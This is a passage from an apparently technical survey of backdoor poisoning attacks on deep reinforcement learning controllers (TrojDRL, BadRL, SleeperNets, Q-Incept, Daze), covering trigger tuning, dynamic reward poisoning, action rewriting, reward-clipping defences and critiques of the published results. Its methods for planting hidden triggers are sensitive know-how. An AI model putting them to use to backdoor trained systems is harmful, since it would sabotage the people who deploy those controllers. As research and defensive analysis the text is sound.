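BadRL differs from the weak version of TrojDRL mainly in that it chooses which states to poison, forces actions, and tunes the trigger. In the extended version of the paper, Cui and colleagues credit the attack's effectiveness largely to choosing which states to poison, but the experiments in that version suggest that it comes mostly from tuning the trigger.

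TrojDRL used a fixed grey square picked by hand. BadRL chooses its pattern using gradients, the directions in which a training example pushes the network's weights. It searches for a trigger whose gradients share as much information as possible with those of the same states without the trigger. Ordinary training should then help maintain the planted response instead of erasing it, so the attacker should need to refresh it less often. Cui and colleagues also expected such a trigger to be harder for defenders to find.

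In the extended version, Cui and colleagues report results on Breakout after removing the trigger tuning or the forced actions. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the clean return.

| Version of BadRL | 0.3% poisoned | 0.03% poisoned | 0.003% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% / 24% | 100% / 97% | 100% / 100% |
| Without trigger tuning | 100% / 0.2% | 93% / 84% | 4% / 98% |
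| Without forced actions | 100% / 53% | 82% / 96% | 88% / 99% |

If training again lasted 80 million steps, the three rates correspond to 240,000, 24,000 and 2,400 poisoned steps.

At a poisoning rate of 0.003%, removing the trigger tuning cut the success rate from 100% to 4%. Cui and colleagues had searched for a good position and color even for the untuned trigger. At 0.03%, it still worked 93% of the time, though with a standard deviation of 13 points. Tuning the trigger therefore accounts for most of the drop in the required poisoning rate, from near TrojDRL's to about a tenth of that.

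How the trigger is tuned also affects whether the attack works. Cui and colleagues tried a variant that optimized the trigger directly against the policy, as one would design an image that a trained classifier mislabels. At the same poisoning rates as the full attack, this variant succeeded 100% of the time on Pong and Q\*bert and 90% on Space Invaders, but 0.4% on Breakout. They argue that such tuning assumes a fixed policy, whereas a policy in training keeps changing.

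Forced actions made less difference. Without them, the attack still succeeded 88% of the time at 0.003%. This is the fairest figure to compare with TrojDRL's weak attacker, since both attackers can alter only observations and rewards. The success rate was 82% at 0.03%, but the two results are within one standard deviation of each other, so the drop may be noise. At 0.3%, Cui and colleagues report a success rate of 100% with a standard deviation of 15 points. One of those numbers must be wrong, because success rates that average 100% can't vary.

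None of these versions removes the choice of states, which would mean combining the tuned trigger and forced actions with evenly spaced or random steps. The only evidence on whether that choice helps is therefore indirect. The version with an untuned trigger keeps both the choice of states and the forced actions, so it should beat TrojDRL if those alone greatly reduced the number of poisoned steps needed. On Breakout, it reached 4% at 0.003%, where TrojDRL reached 27%. At 0.03% it reached 93%, while TrojDRL had originally reached at least 99% at 0.025%. The triggers and tests differ, so these results don't show that choosing states is useless, but they give no sign that it reduces the number of poisoned steps needed.

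The tabular case suggests that choosing states this way could make a response harder to plant. A high attack value means that the target action is much worse than the best one, and in a table a bonus has to exceed that gap before the controller switches to the target action. But the controller also has to learn the response in fewer kinds of state, which should be easier. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger in a network.

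The choice of states probably matters more after training, when the attacker wants each appearance of the trigger to do as much damage as possible. On Breakout, BadRL showed its trigger at 0.47% of test steps and reduced the controller's score by 85%. On Pong, it showed the trigger at 4.7% of steps and wiped out the score. Showing the trigger rarely after training is different from poisoning few steps during training, and Cui and colleagues present both as results of the same sparse strategy.

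A later paper, *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, isolated the effect of choosing which steps to poison in an attack on a small wheeled robot. Poisoning the 5% of training steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, produced a success rate of 83.5%. Poisoning the same number of steps at random lowered the rate to 51.6%, while normal performance stayed about the same. This is better evidence that the choice of steps can matter, but 5% is more than a thousand times BadRL's rate. The attack also trained the policy directly toward the target action instead of altering rewards, and it ranked steps by advantage rather than by the harm the target action would do.

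Researchers are still looking for better ways to choose which steps to poison. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* selects them by the reward still to come in the episode and the error in the critic's prediction. Its attack also uses a new kind of trigger, so, as with BadRL, a low poisoning rate for the complete attack would not show how much the step selection contributed.

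BadRL's rate also leaves out the attacker's preparation. The attacker has to practice in a simulator to estimate Q\*, and those steps don't count as poisoned because they happen outside the victim's training. It also needs gradients from a policy network to tune the trigger. Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm, but a network it trained in the simulator could presumably supply the gradients. TrojDRL's weak attacker needs only a fixed pattern and a schedule. A fair comparison would consider this extra work along with BadRL's smaller number of poisoned steps.

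Heavier poisoning damaged BadRL's controllers, as it had TrojDRL's. With 0.3% of steps poisoned, the full attack worked every time, but the controller kept only 24% of its normal score on Breakout. With an untuned trigger, it could hardly play at all. The poisoning rate alone can't explain this, since TrojDRL's untargeted attacks poisoned up to 0.4% of steps on some games without a comparable loss. Forcing actions in critical states may be part of the reason. When the attack makes the paddle stand still just as the ball arrives, the controller loses a life and the chance to practice what comes next. Without forced actions, the controller kept 53% of its score at the same rate, which fits this explanation but doesn't explain why it still lost nearly half.

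## How large must each reward change be?

TrojDRL and BadRL replaced rewards with fixed amounts, such as +1 for the target action and −1 for anything else, regardless of how much future reward was at stake in that state. This worked on Atari games, but in *SleeperNets* Rathbun and colleagues argued that it can't work everywhere. A controller's choice of action depends on both the immediate reward and all the reward expected later, so the change an attacker needs varies by state and can be many times larger than any unaltered reward.

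### Two environments where fixed rewards fail

The argument is based on two small invented environments. In both, the attacker uses static reward poisoning, which sets the reward at every triggered step to +c for the target action and −c for any other action, where c is a constant.

In the first environment, the target action earns nothing further, while the other action leads to a state called Survive that pays c at every step from then on. If the trigger appears at the start, the two actions are worth

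target action: c

other action: −c + (c + γc + γ²c + …) = c/(1 − γ) − c

The other action is worth more whenever γ exceeds 1/2, so the controller learns to ignore the trigger. This threshold comes from a sum that leaves the first reward in Survive undiscounted. The usual discounting raises it to 2/3, which hardly matters because discount factors in practice are often around 0.99. At 0.99, the other action is worth 98c and the target action c. Poisoning more steps doesn't help, since the controller only learns the same two values more accurately.

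The proof sets the reward in Survive equal to the attacker's constant, so it shows that every fixed bonus fails in some environment. This is weaker than showing that a single environment defeats every fixed bonus. An attacker who knows the environment can often pick a larger constant. Rathbun and colleagues' *Adversarial Inception* uses a similar example in which the good state always gives a reward of 1. With γ at 0.99, the future rewards are worth 99, so the bonus and the penalty must each exceed 49.5. With γ at 0.999, they must each exceed 499.5. As in the earlier table-based example, each change must exceed half the gap in value between the actions.

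A larger constant does not always work, because the controller also receives the bonus when the trigger appears later, which makes surviving more attractive. If the trigger appears on 1% of the later steps, the constant in this example has to be about 97 instead of 49.5. Above a rate of about 2%, no constant is large enough, because increasing the constant adds more to the value of surviving than to the advantage of the target action.

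The second environment concerns the clean return. The controller can take a fast route to the finish, through one intermediate state, or a slow route through two. Finishing pays c, so without tampering the fast route is better because discounting shrinks the payment less. The attacker now inserts the trigger in each state with probability β, the poisoning rate, and the controller has learned to collect the bonus each time. From the start, the routes are worth

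fast route: γβc + γ²c

slow route: γβc + γ²βc + γ³c

The slow route has the higher return when γ is greater than 1 − β. The warehouse cart would have the same incentive to take a detour, since every extra step is another chance to see a yellow square and be rewarded for turning left.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus equal to the reward for finishing, this failure occurs only at poisoning rates above 1%, far higher than the successful Atari attacks used. If the bonus is ten times as large, a rate just over 0.1% is enough. An attacker who raises the bonus to overcome the first problem therefore makes the second one worse.

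### Cancelling the future

SleeperNets uses dynamic reward poisoning, which sets each altered reward from an estimate of what comes next. It changes two rewards for every trigger:

reward at the triggered step = bonus − γ × V(next state)

reward at the step before = original reward − γ × V(triggered state) + γ × V(same state without the trigger)

In the theoretical version, the bonus is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The subtraction at the triggered step cancels the future reward that the controller would otherwise count. Suppose the controller takes the target action and the next state is worth 50. With γ at 0.99, the discounted future is 49.5, so the altered reward is 1 − 49.5 = −48.5. The learner then adds back the 49.5 and gets 1. Any other action comes to 0, however good its consequences.

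Even a reward of −48.5 can teach the controller to obey the trigger if the alternatives are worse. The table gives worked examples for two triggered states, one in which the target action has almost no downside and one in which it causes a crash.

| | Target action costs little | Target action causes a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Value of next state after target action | 50 | 0 |
| Value of next state after other action | 51 | 50 |
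| Total with fixed rewards of +1 and −1 (target, other) | 50.5, 49.5 | 1, 48.5 |
| Dynamic rewards (target, other) | −48.5, −50.5 | +1, −49.5 |
| Total with dynamic rewards (target, other) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the harmless state, fixed rewards of +1 and −1 are enough, and the dynamic rule makes changes about fifty times larger than necessary because it cancels all future reward, while the attacker only has to overcome the difference in reward between two futures. In the crash state, the fixed rule fails unless the constant exceeds 24.75. The dynamic rule works in both states without the attacker having to know which is which, but its changes are often far larger than needed.

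The change to the previous step's reward protects normal behavior. A triggered state is now worth at most 1, while the same state without the trigger may be worth 50, so the controller would otherwise learn to avoid whatever seemed to lead to triggers. Adding 0.99 × (50 − 1), or about 48.5, to the previous reward makes up the difference. In this example, a single trigger produces two large changes in opposite directions, while a fixed rule makes one.

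### What the theorems guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues proved two theorems about the tampered environment. First, a policy is optimal in triggered states exactly when it takes the target action in all of them with probability 1. Second, a policy is optimal in ordinary states exactly when it is optimal in the original environment. To support the second theorem, they proved the stronger result that tampering leaves the values of ordinary states unchanged under every policy.

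Together, the theorems mean that a learner which finds the best policy in the tampered environment achieves both of the attacker's aims. They rest on several assumptions:

- Triggered states never occur in the clean environment.
- Each triggered state corresponds to exactly one ordinary state, so the trigger doesn't erase anything that distinguishes two states.
- The attacker knows the current policy's true value in every state.
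- Rewards can take any size.
- The learner reaches an optimal policy.

Neural networks are not generally guaranteed to meet the last condition. The theorems also hold at any poisoning rate below 100%, so they give no minimum number of poisoned steps. If the trigger appeared once in a billion steps, the optimal policy would still obey it, but no training run would be long enough to find that policy.

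The attacker can't know the true values, so SleeperNets waits until an episode is over and adds up the discounted rewards that followed each step. It then picks steps at random, writes the trigger into the recorded observations and changes the rewards before the learner uses the record. TrojDRL and BadRL have to act during the episode, before the later rewards are known.

This requires more access than tampering with a game. In the conference version of the paper, Rathbun and colleagues stated that the attacker needs direct control over the victim's training process, and defended this assumption by citing the 5,175 breaches in a 2024 Verizon report. Two years later, in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues counted their earlier attack among those with unrealistically invasive assumptions, because it needs access to the training machine's memory.

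### Results in six environments

The experiments used PPO on two Atari games, a racing game, a highway-merging task, a simulated robot car and bitcoin trading. The attack used +c or −c instead of the theoretical bonus of 1 or 0, and it could cancel all, half or none of the future value. The budget in the table is the largest share of observations that could receive the trigger. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the clean return relative to an untampered controller, capped at 100%. TrojDRL-W is TrojDRL without forced actions, and BadRL-M is BadRL with a handmade trigger.

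| Environment | Budget | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q\*bert | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
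| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |

On the first three tasks, TrojDRL's fixed rewards did almost as well as dynamic ones. In these tasks, one wrong action seems to do little harm. A bitcoin trader that makes a bad trade can reverse it the next day, and a Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without consequence. In Highway Merge, however, the target action is to merge right, which can cause a collision. This pattern fits the theory, under which a fixed bonus should fail where the target action gives up a lot of future reward.

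Car Racing is the clearest example of the tradeoff between attack success and clean return. Raising TrojDRL-W's constant from 5 to 10 increased its success rate from 18% to 73% but reduced the share of the clean return it kept from 96% to 27%. Car Racing also provides the best evidence for dynamic rewards, because the researchers varied how much of the future value SleeperNets cancelled. All the results below use a constant of 10.

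| Attack on Car Racing | Attack success rate | Clean return |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL-W | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| SleeperNets, no future value cancelled | 22.3% | 98.4% |
| SleeperNets, half cancelled | 73.7% | 94.1% |
| SleeperNets, all cancelled | 100% | 97.0% |

Without cancelling, SleeperNets planted the trigger less reliably than TrojDRL-W, but the controller could still drive. The compensation at the previous step is probably part of the reason. It likely also helped that SleeperNets adds the trigger to the record afterward, so the car never spins off the track in response to it during training.

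Cancelling mattered much less elsewhere. The attack reached 100% success on Breakout and Safety Car with or without it. On Q\*bert, cancelling raised the success rate from 76% to 100% with a constant of 1 but made no difference with a constant of 5. The main result for Safety Car, with its 96.5% clean return, comes from the attack without cancelling.

Each figure averages only three training runs, and some averages mix complete successes with complete failures. One version of SleeperNets succeeded 66.7% of the time on bitcoin trading, with a standard deviation of 57.7 points. Only two runs at 100% and one at zero fit those numbers. TrojDRL-W's 73% on Car Racing likewise fits two runs near 100% and one near 20%. That average therefore means the attack works in most training runs and largely fails in others, not that each controller obeys the trigger about three times out of four.

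### How the rate fell to 0.0006%

SleeperNets often used much less than its budget because it paused whenever its measured success rate was 100%. Its poisoning rate fell to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on bitcoin trading, or 10 and 6 triggered steps per million. The number of altered rewards was up to twice the number of triggered steps.

These are among the lowest published rates, but they result as much from the pause as from the reward rule. All three attacks used the same pause. An attack that stays near 99.8%, as TrojDRL-W did on Breakout, may seldom qualify for the pause and will keep using its budget, although its trigger works nearly as well. Pausing at 99% might have narrowed the gap considerably, but nobody has reported that comparison.

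To know when to pause, the attacker must also keep testing the controller with the trigger throughout training, and the rate does not include this testing.

BadRL-M used less than its budget for a different reason. It poisons only states where the target action would do great harm, and Highway Merge has very few of them. It therefore poisoned almost nothing there, which partly explains its 0.2% success rate. On Q\*bert it also began slowly, but it caught up and used nearly the full 0.03%.

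### The threshold on Highway Merge

Rathbun and colleagues varied the budget and the constant separately on Highway Merge, the hardest of the six tasks for the rival attacks. The next table shows the effect of the budget with the constant fixed at 40. Each cell again gives success and clean return.

| Budget | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% / 99.9% | 4.7% / 98.9% | 0.2% / 100% |
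| 0.25% | 95.1% / 98.8% | 5.0% / 97.1% | 0.3% / 100% |
| 0.5% | 100% / 99.1% | 57.2% / 88.7% | 0.2% / 100% |
| 1% | 100% / 96.5% | 73.0% / 82.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| 2.5% | 100% / 98.0% | 92.1% / 89.1% | 10.9% / 99.4% |
| 5% | 99.9% / 77.4% | 83.9% / 64.8% | 37.4% / 93.7% |

The last two columns above are labeled according to the paper's main text, because its appendix appears to swap their names. The main text describes TrojDRL-W as the only competing method to exceed 90%, reducing the clean return by 11%, and BadRL-M as never exceeding 40%. The 57.2% at a budget of 0.5% also matches TrojDRL-W's result elsewhere in the paper.

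SleeperNets failed in all three runs at a budget of 0.1% and nearly always worked in all three at 0.25%, so it has a sharp threshold somewhere between the two. This resembles the table-based example, where the choice doesn't change until the target action's estimated value exceeds the other's. Forgetting may sharpen the threshold if triggers are so rare that the network loses what it learned from one before it sees the next.

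Fast learning may also contribute. *Adversarial Inception* notes that controllers learn Highway Merge very quickly. Once a controller has settled on merging left, it will seldom try merging right, so a slow attack could run out of useful examples. The experiments don't separate these explanations or vary the length of training, so it is unclear whether the threshold is a share of steps or an absolute number.

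The threshold doesn't carry over to other tasks. On bitcoin trading, SleeperNets succeeded every time with a budget of 0.005%, one twentieth of the amount that failed here.

A budget of 5% reduced the clean return under SleeperNets to 77%. The standard deviation was 36 points, so one of the three runs probably did very badly. According to the theorems, there should be no loss at any poisoning rate, so training a network departs from the theory here.

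The other experiment held the budget at 0.5% and varied the constant.

| Constant | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL-W success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 11.4% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 30.6% |
| 40 | 100% | 57.2% |
| 50 | 100% | 56.7% |

BadRL-M never succeeded more than 0.2% of the time. SleeperNets did better with a constant of 10 than TrojDRL-W did with 50, and TrojDRL-W stopped improving after 40. TrojDRL-W's results are noisy: with a constant of 30, it succeeded 30.6% of the time here and 17.3% in another of the paper's tables with the same budget.

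These constants are large for the task. In *Adversarial Inception*, controllers earned a total reward of about 15 per episode of Highway Merge. A single reward of 10 is two thirds of that total, and a reward of 40 is more than two and a half times as large.

Together, the two experiments also show that an attacker can't always make up for fewer triggered steps by using larger rewards. At full use of the budget, 0.1% with a constant of 40 means 1,000 triggered steps per million and rewards that total 40,000, ignoring signs. That attack succeeded 1.1% of the time. A budget of 0.5% with a constant of 10 means 5,000 triggered steps and a similar total of 50,000, but it succeeded 83.6% of the time. Above the threshold, larger rewards make up for fewer steps more effectively. Budgets of 0.25% with a constant of 40 and 0.5% with a constant of 20 both total 100,000, and they succeeded 95.1% and 98.9%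 of the time.

Neither experiment tests dynamic rewards, because the researchers turned the cancelling off so that all three attacks would use rewards of the same size at the triggered step. They credit SleeperNets' large lead to its access to the completed episode. But SleeperNets chose its steps at random, and with the cancelling off it used that access only to compensate the previous step. It isn't obvious why this would make the target action more attractive in triggered states, so the cause of the lead is uncertain.

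Separate runs suggest that cancelling can make up for a smaller constant. With a constant of 10, success was 83.5% with no cancelling, 78.0% with half cancelling, and 99.3% with full cancelling. With a constant of 5, success averaged only 33.5% even with full cancelling, probably because one run succeeded and two failed.

### Weakened rivals and later retests

In these comparisons, Rathbun and colleagues used versions of TrojDRL and BadRL that lacked features the originals could use. They left out TrojDRL's forced actions because they consider such actions easier to detect and of no theoretical benefit. They left out BadRL's tuned trigger because tuning requires access to the policy network and any attack could adopt a tuned trigger. They expect that SleeperNets would need an even smaller budget with a tuned trigger, but they didn't test this.

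Testing BadRL without its tuned trigger is reasonable for comparing reward rules, because giving one attack a better trigger would mix the effect of the trigger with the effect of the rewards. It is less suitable for deciding which complete attack needs the fewest changes. The tuned trigger accounted for most of BadRL's low poisoning rate on Breakout, so the full attack is much closer to SleeperNets than the table makes it look.

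The selection of results also favored SleeperNets. For each task, the researchers reported each attack's best result. They tried two settings for TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M, but six for SleeperNets (two constants combined with three levels of cancelling). On Safety Car, the best of the six kept 96.5% of the clean return, while the other five kept between 74% and 94%, averaging 82%, close to TrojDRL-W's 81%. All six reached 100% success, so selection doesn't explain SleeperNets' advantage in success rate.

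The researchers favored the rival attacks, TrojDRL and BadRL, by choosing constants and budgets to suit them. The lower constant was the smallest at which those attacks had some success, and the higher one was meant to be the largest that didn't seriously damage the clean return. On Highway Merge, the researchers also did the full set of SleeperNets runs with constants of 5 and 10, compared with 30 and 40 for its rivals.

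In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues, who had no stake in SleeperNets, retested TrojDRL and BadRL on a mix of discrete and continuous tasks. Their own attack beat BadRL's success rate by at least 55%, and beat TrojDRL by at least 3% on success and at least 11% on clean return. BadRL again failed mainly at planting the trigger, while TrojDRL's weakness again showed up more in normal performance.

The same group later tested SleeperNets as well, in *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where they compared four attacks on nine control tasks and poisoned at most 0.4% of steps. They added forced actions to every attack, which removes one of the handicaps in the original comparison, but they too left BadRL's tuned trigger out of their main tests.

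A side experiment restored BadRL's tuned trigger and attacked controllers that had already learned their tasks. On classic control tasks, BadRL succeeded 70% of the time without the tuned trigger and 67% with it. On tasks with simulated physics, such as landing a spacecraft, the rates were 28% and 33%. Both differences are much smaller than the variation in the results. Tuning had a large effect on Breakout, but at a poisoning rate more than a hundred times lower. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Cui and colleagues' attack also reached 100% success with or without tuning. A handmade trigger therefore seems to weaken the attack seriously only when the poisoning rate is tiny.

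SleeperNets did far worse in this retest than in its own paper. It succeeded 0.2%, 8% and 21% of the time on three simulated robots. TrojDRL succeeded 79% of the time on one of them, Hopper, but cut that robot's performance to 2% of normal. It almost never succeeded on the other two. A trigger is harder to plant in these robots because they have continuous actions and had already been trained.

The choice of constant may have mattered too. Ma and colleagues used a constant of 5 for SleeperNets on every task and cancelled half the future value. The original SleeperNets experiments used constants from 0.05 on bitcoin trading to 50 on Highway Merge, so a single value was unlikely to suit all nine tasks. With rough estimates, partial cancelling and a neural network, the attacker still has to find a constant that suits the task. Dynamic rewards were meant to remove this need, and in theory they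 do, because any positive bonus is enough once the future value cancels exactly.

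## What happens when rewards must stay within their normal range?

A trainer can block very large reward changes with a line or two of code. Most environments can only produce rewards within a certain range, so the training program can reject any reward outside it or clip the reward to the nearest allowed value. The warehouse cart's normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, so clipping would turn the attacker's +50 into 1 and the −50 into 0. Limits like this defeated the TrojDRL and SleeperNets attacks on most of the tasks where Rathbun and colleagues tested them. But researchers have since planted triggers using rewards that stay within the normal range, and even by tampering with something else and leaving the rewards unchanged.

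### What a limit can and can't prevent

Many trainers already clip rewards for reasons unrelated to security. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an early video-game controller trained with every positive reward changed to 1 and every negative reward changed to −1, so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scores. This rule doesn't stop some attacks because it allows rewards outside a game's normal range. For example, Q\*bert's rewards never fall below 0, but the rule leaves a false penalty of −1 unchanged. TrojDRL's original attack used only +1 and −1, so the usual Atari clipping would not have affected it.

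Clipping rewards too tightly discards information about their size. According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), eating a ghost in Pac-Man can earn up to 1,600 points, which clipping reduces to 1. The controller then learns to collect frequent rewards instead of large ones, and may play quite differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists this loss of information as a drawback of clipping. Clipping at the environment's true minimum and maximum avoids the problem because it never changes a genuine reward, but the trainer has to know the true range.

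A limit on rewards caps the attacker's bonus, so it protects states where the gap in value between the two actions is larger than the cap. At the junction, a right turn is worth 1.2 to the cart and a left turn, which is only a detour, is worth 0.8. If neither turn earns an immediate reward and rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can add at most 1 for a left turn and can't penalize a right turn. The bonus raises the left turn's value to 1.8, so the attack works. If the left turn instead sent the cart into a wall and ended the episode, it would be worth only the bonus of 1. That is less than the right turn's 1.2, so the attack would fail however many rewards the attacker changed.

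The gap can be much larger when good behavior keeps earning rewards. In the earlier example from *Adversarial Inception*, the good action is worth 99, while the target action is worth at most 1 under the limit. Forcing the controller to take the target action gives it more practice with that action but doesn't help the attacker, because the consequences are just as bad.

Reward limits also disrupt dynamic reward poisoning, which relies on large negative rewards to cancel the value of future rewards. In the earlier example with a harmless triggered state, the dynamic rule gave −48.5 for the target action and −50.5 for the other. Clipping rewards to the range 0 to 1 turns both into 0, which erases the difference the controller was supposed to learn.

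### How the older attacks performed under limits

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets and TrojDRL on four Atari games, with every altered reward confined to the range of unaltered rewards seen so far in training. They chose settings that let both attacks use that whole range. In their 2026 paper on simulators, they ran the same attacks on the same games, apparently without limits. The table compares the attack success rates, averaged over five training runs. The poisoning rate was 0.3%, except for Breakout with limits, where it was 0.1%.

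| Game | SleeperNets, no limits | SleeperNets, limits | TrojDRL, no limits | TrojDRL, limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 100% | 55.6% | 88.2% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 100% | 0% | 95.7% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 100% | 11.3% | 98.6% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 99.3% |

The exception is Breakout, where a single wrong move usually does little harm. In Frogger, the target action is to move down, and doing so at the wrong moment can end the game.

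The effect was even stronger on Highway Merge, where SleeperNets had succeeded every time with no reward limits and 0.5% of steps poisoned. Once rewards were limited, it succeeded only 1.5% of the time, even with 10% of steps poisoned.

Poisoning more steps sometimes made the older attacks less successful. On Frogger, SleeperNets succeeded 46% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1% but never at 0.3%. Rathbun and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the target action was the worse choice even with the largest permitted bonus, and more examples taught the controller this more reliably.

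### Rewriting the recorded action

Q-Incept, the attack in *Adversarial Inception*, works within the normal reward range by changing which action gets credit for a good outcome. After an episode ends, it finds steps where the controller did something useful, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. Suppose the cart turned right at the junction and then made a delivery. In the altered record, it saw a yellow square, turned left, and made the same delivery.

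The learner now estimates the value of a left turn at 2.2, the bonus of 1 plus the 1.2 that the right turn was actually worth, even if a real left turn would hit the wall. In the example with endless rewards, the target action is worth 100 and the other action 99. The attacker no longer needs a reward large enough to outweigh a disaster, because the disaster never appears in the training data. Q-Incept also poisons some steps with bad outcomes by keeping the recorded action and giving the lowest reward, so that the learner associates ignoring the trigger with failure.

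Rathbun and colleagues proved that an idealized version of this attack keeps every altered reward within the normal range and still has the same two guarantees as SleeperNets, one for triggered states and one for ordinary states. The proofs make the same assumptions about triggered states and the learner, and also assume that the attacker knows the best action in every state. Rangi and colleagues had earlier proved a related result for attackers who impose a complete policy. They showed that bounded reward changes can fail alone but succeed when the attacker also changes actions.

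The guarantee for triggered states is a little weaker than it sounds, because the target action may only tie with the best action. The idealized attack offsets each bonus by lowering the previous step's reward, so the bonus is limited by how far that reward can fall. A tie results when both the previous and current rewards are already at the minimum, which is probably common in games where most steps earn nothing.

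In the experiments, Rathbun and colleagues used a stronger rule that always gives the highest reward seen so far for the target action and the lowest for any other. The limits can then prevent the attack from fully compensating at the previous step, so the proof about normal behavior doesn't strictly cover the attack they tested. Judging by the clean returns, this gap made little difference in practice.

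### Results within the normal range

The seven test environments were four Atari games, Highway Merge, a simulated robot car and CAGE-2, an exercise in defending a computer network. Rathbun and colleagues trained the controllers with PPO and tested two poisoning rates in each environment. The last column gives the approximate number of triggered steps at the higher rate.

| Environment | Success at lower rate | Success at higher rate | Triggered steps |
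|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 100% at 0.1% | 100% at 0.3% | 45,000 |
| Frogger | 89.5% at 0.1% | 100% at 0.3% | 30,000 |
| Pacman | 60.1% at 0.1% | 100% at 0.3% | 120,000 |
| Breakout | 100% at 0.05% | 100% at 0.1% | 15,000 |
| Safety Car | 100% at 0.05% | 100% at 0.1% | 3,000 |
| CAGE-2 | 30.6% at 0.5% | 93.2% at 1% | 50,000 |
| Highway Merge | 53.0% at 7.5% | 61.6% at 10% | 10,000 |

At the higher poisoning rates, clean returns on the four Atari games were 93% to 106% of those Rathbun and colleagues later reported for untampered controllers. On Highway Merge, Q-Incept's controllers earned 14.85 per episode, about 2% less than SleeperNets' controllers, which had hardly learned the trigger. The largest apparent loss was on Pacman at the lower rate, where the return was 73% of the untampered figure. But Pacman scores vary widely between training runs, and the return was higher when the attack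 poisoned more steps.

On Q\*bert, Q-Incept still succeeded 98.3% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.03%, or about 4,500 triggered steps, but only 21.1% of the time at 0.01%. SleeperNets, with no limits on its reward changes, needed a rate of at most 0.03% on the same game. Staying within the normal range therefore seems to require few extra triggered steps on Q\*bert. It requires far more on Highway Merge, where Q-Incept poisoned twenty times as large a share of training as SleeperNets and still succeeded less often.

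Rathbun and colleagues attribute the difficulty of attacking Highway Merge partly to the fast learning mentioned earlier. Its rewards are also never negative, so the attacker can't give real penalties, and an episode ends as soon as the car crashes. They suggest designers might use features like these to make a task harder to attack.

Inaccurate estimates of which actions are good also limited the attack. When the researchers gave it a network that had already learned the highway task, its success rate rose to 93.4%. An attacker who can practice on the task beforehand would therefore have a considerable advantage.

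Q-Incept depends on changing the recorded actions, at least on CAGE-2. Without those changes, its success rate there at 1% poisoning fell from 93% to below 5%, even though it still altered rewards at carefully chosen steps. Q-Incept changed the recorded action at about half of the poisoned steps in most environments, and at about 87% by the end of training on CAGE-2. A count of altered rewards would not include these changes.

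### The access it needs

Q-Incept needs the same access to stored episodes as SleeperNets, but it must also rewrite the actions. It also trains its own network on the controller's experience to estimate how good each action was. On Q\*bert, this slowed training to 730 steps per second, compared with 1,038 under SleeperNets.

The attack also worked on DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that stores and reuses old experience. It succeeded 92.6% of the time on Q\*bert with 0.5% of steps poisoned. But changes made early in training could become outdated, so for this test the researchers altered the data each time the learner drew it from storage, which requires continuing access to the learner's memory.

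*TooBadRL* describes a less invasive way to keep rewards on their usual scale, by setting the bonus to the highest reward seen during an initial period without tampering. But its attack forces the controller to take the target action and doesn't rewrite the record, so the controller still experiences the action's consequences. By the arithmetic above, a bonus of that size should fail wherever those consequences are bad enough.

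### Planting a trigger without changing rewards

In Daze, the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the attacker develops the simulator and can neither see nor change the rewards. As described earlier, the simulator imposes random actions on a controller that ignores the trigger. It also doesn't carry out the target action when the controller chooses it in a triggered state, so the action does no harm.

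Daze and Q-Incept both hide the real consequences of the target action from the learner. Daze also punishes the other actions, and using it requires no knowledge of the task. It relies on random actions being worse than deliberate ones, which is true of nearly every task worth training a controller for. Rathbun and colleagues proved that any optimal policy in the tampered simulator takes the target action in all triggered states and is also optimal in the original environment. The proof again assumes that triggered states don't occur naturally.

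The attack was tested with PPO on three standard simulated robots, two custom robot tasks and four Atari games, with five training runs each. The disrupted steps are those at which the simulator replaced the controller's actions.

| Task | Triggered steps | Disrupted steps | Attack success rate | Clean return, relative to untampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 94% |
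| Hopper | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 111% |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | slightly higher |
| Intersection | 1% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 95% |
| Waiter | 1% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 89% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 104% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 126% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 94% |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 98% |

The robots choose from a continuous range of actions, so Rathbun and colleagues counted an action as a success if every part of it was within 0.2 of the target. On the three standard robots, they also marked triggered and disrupted states with an artificial signal in the observation. This makes the trigger much easier to learn than a detail in a camera image. The custom tasks and Atari games used triggers in the image, and the attack still succeeded more than 92% of the time on all of them.

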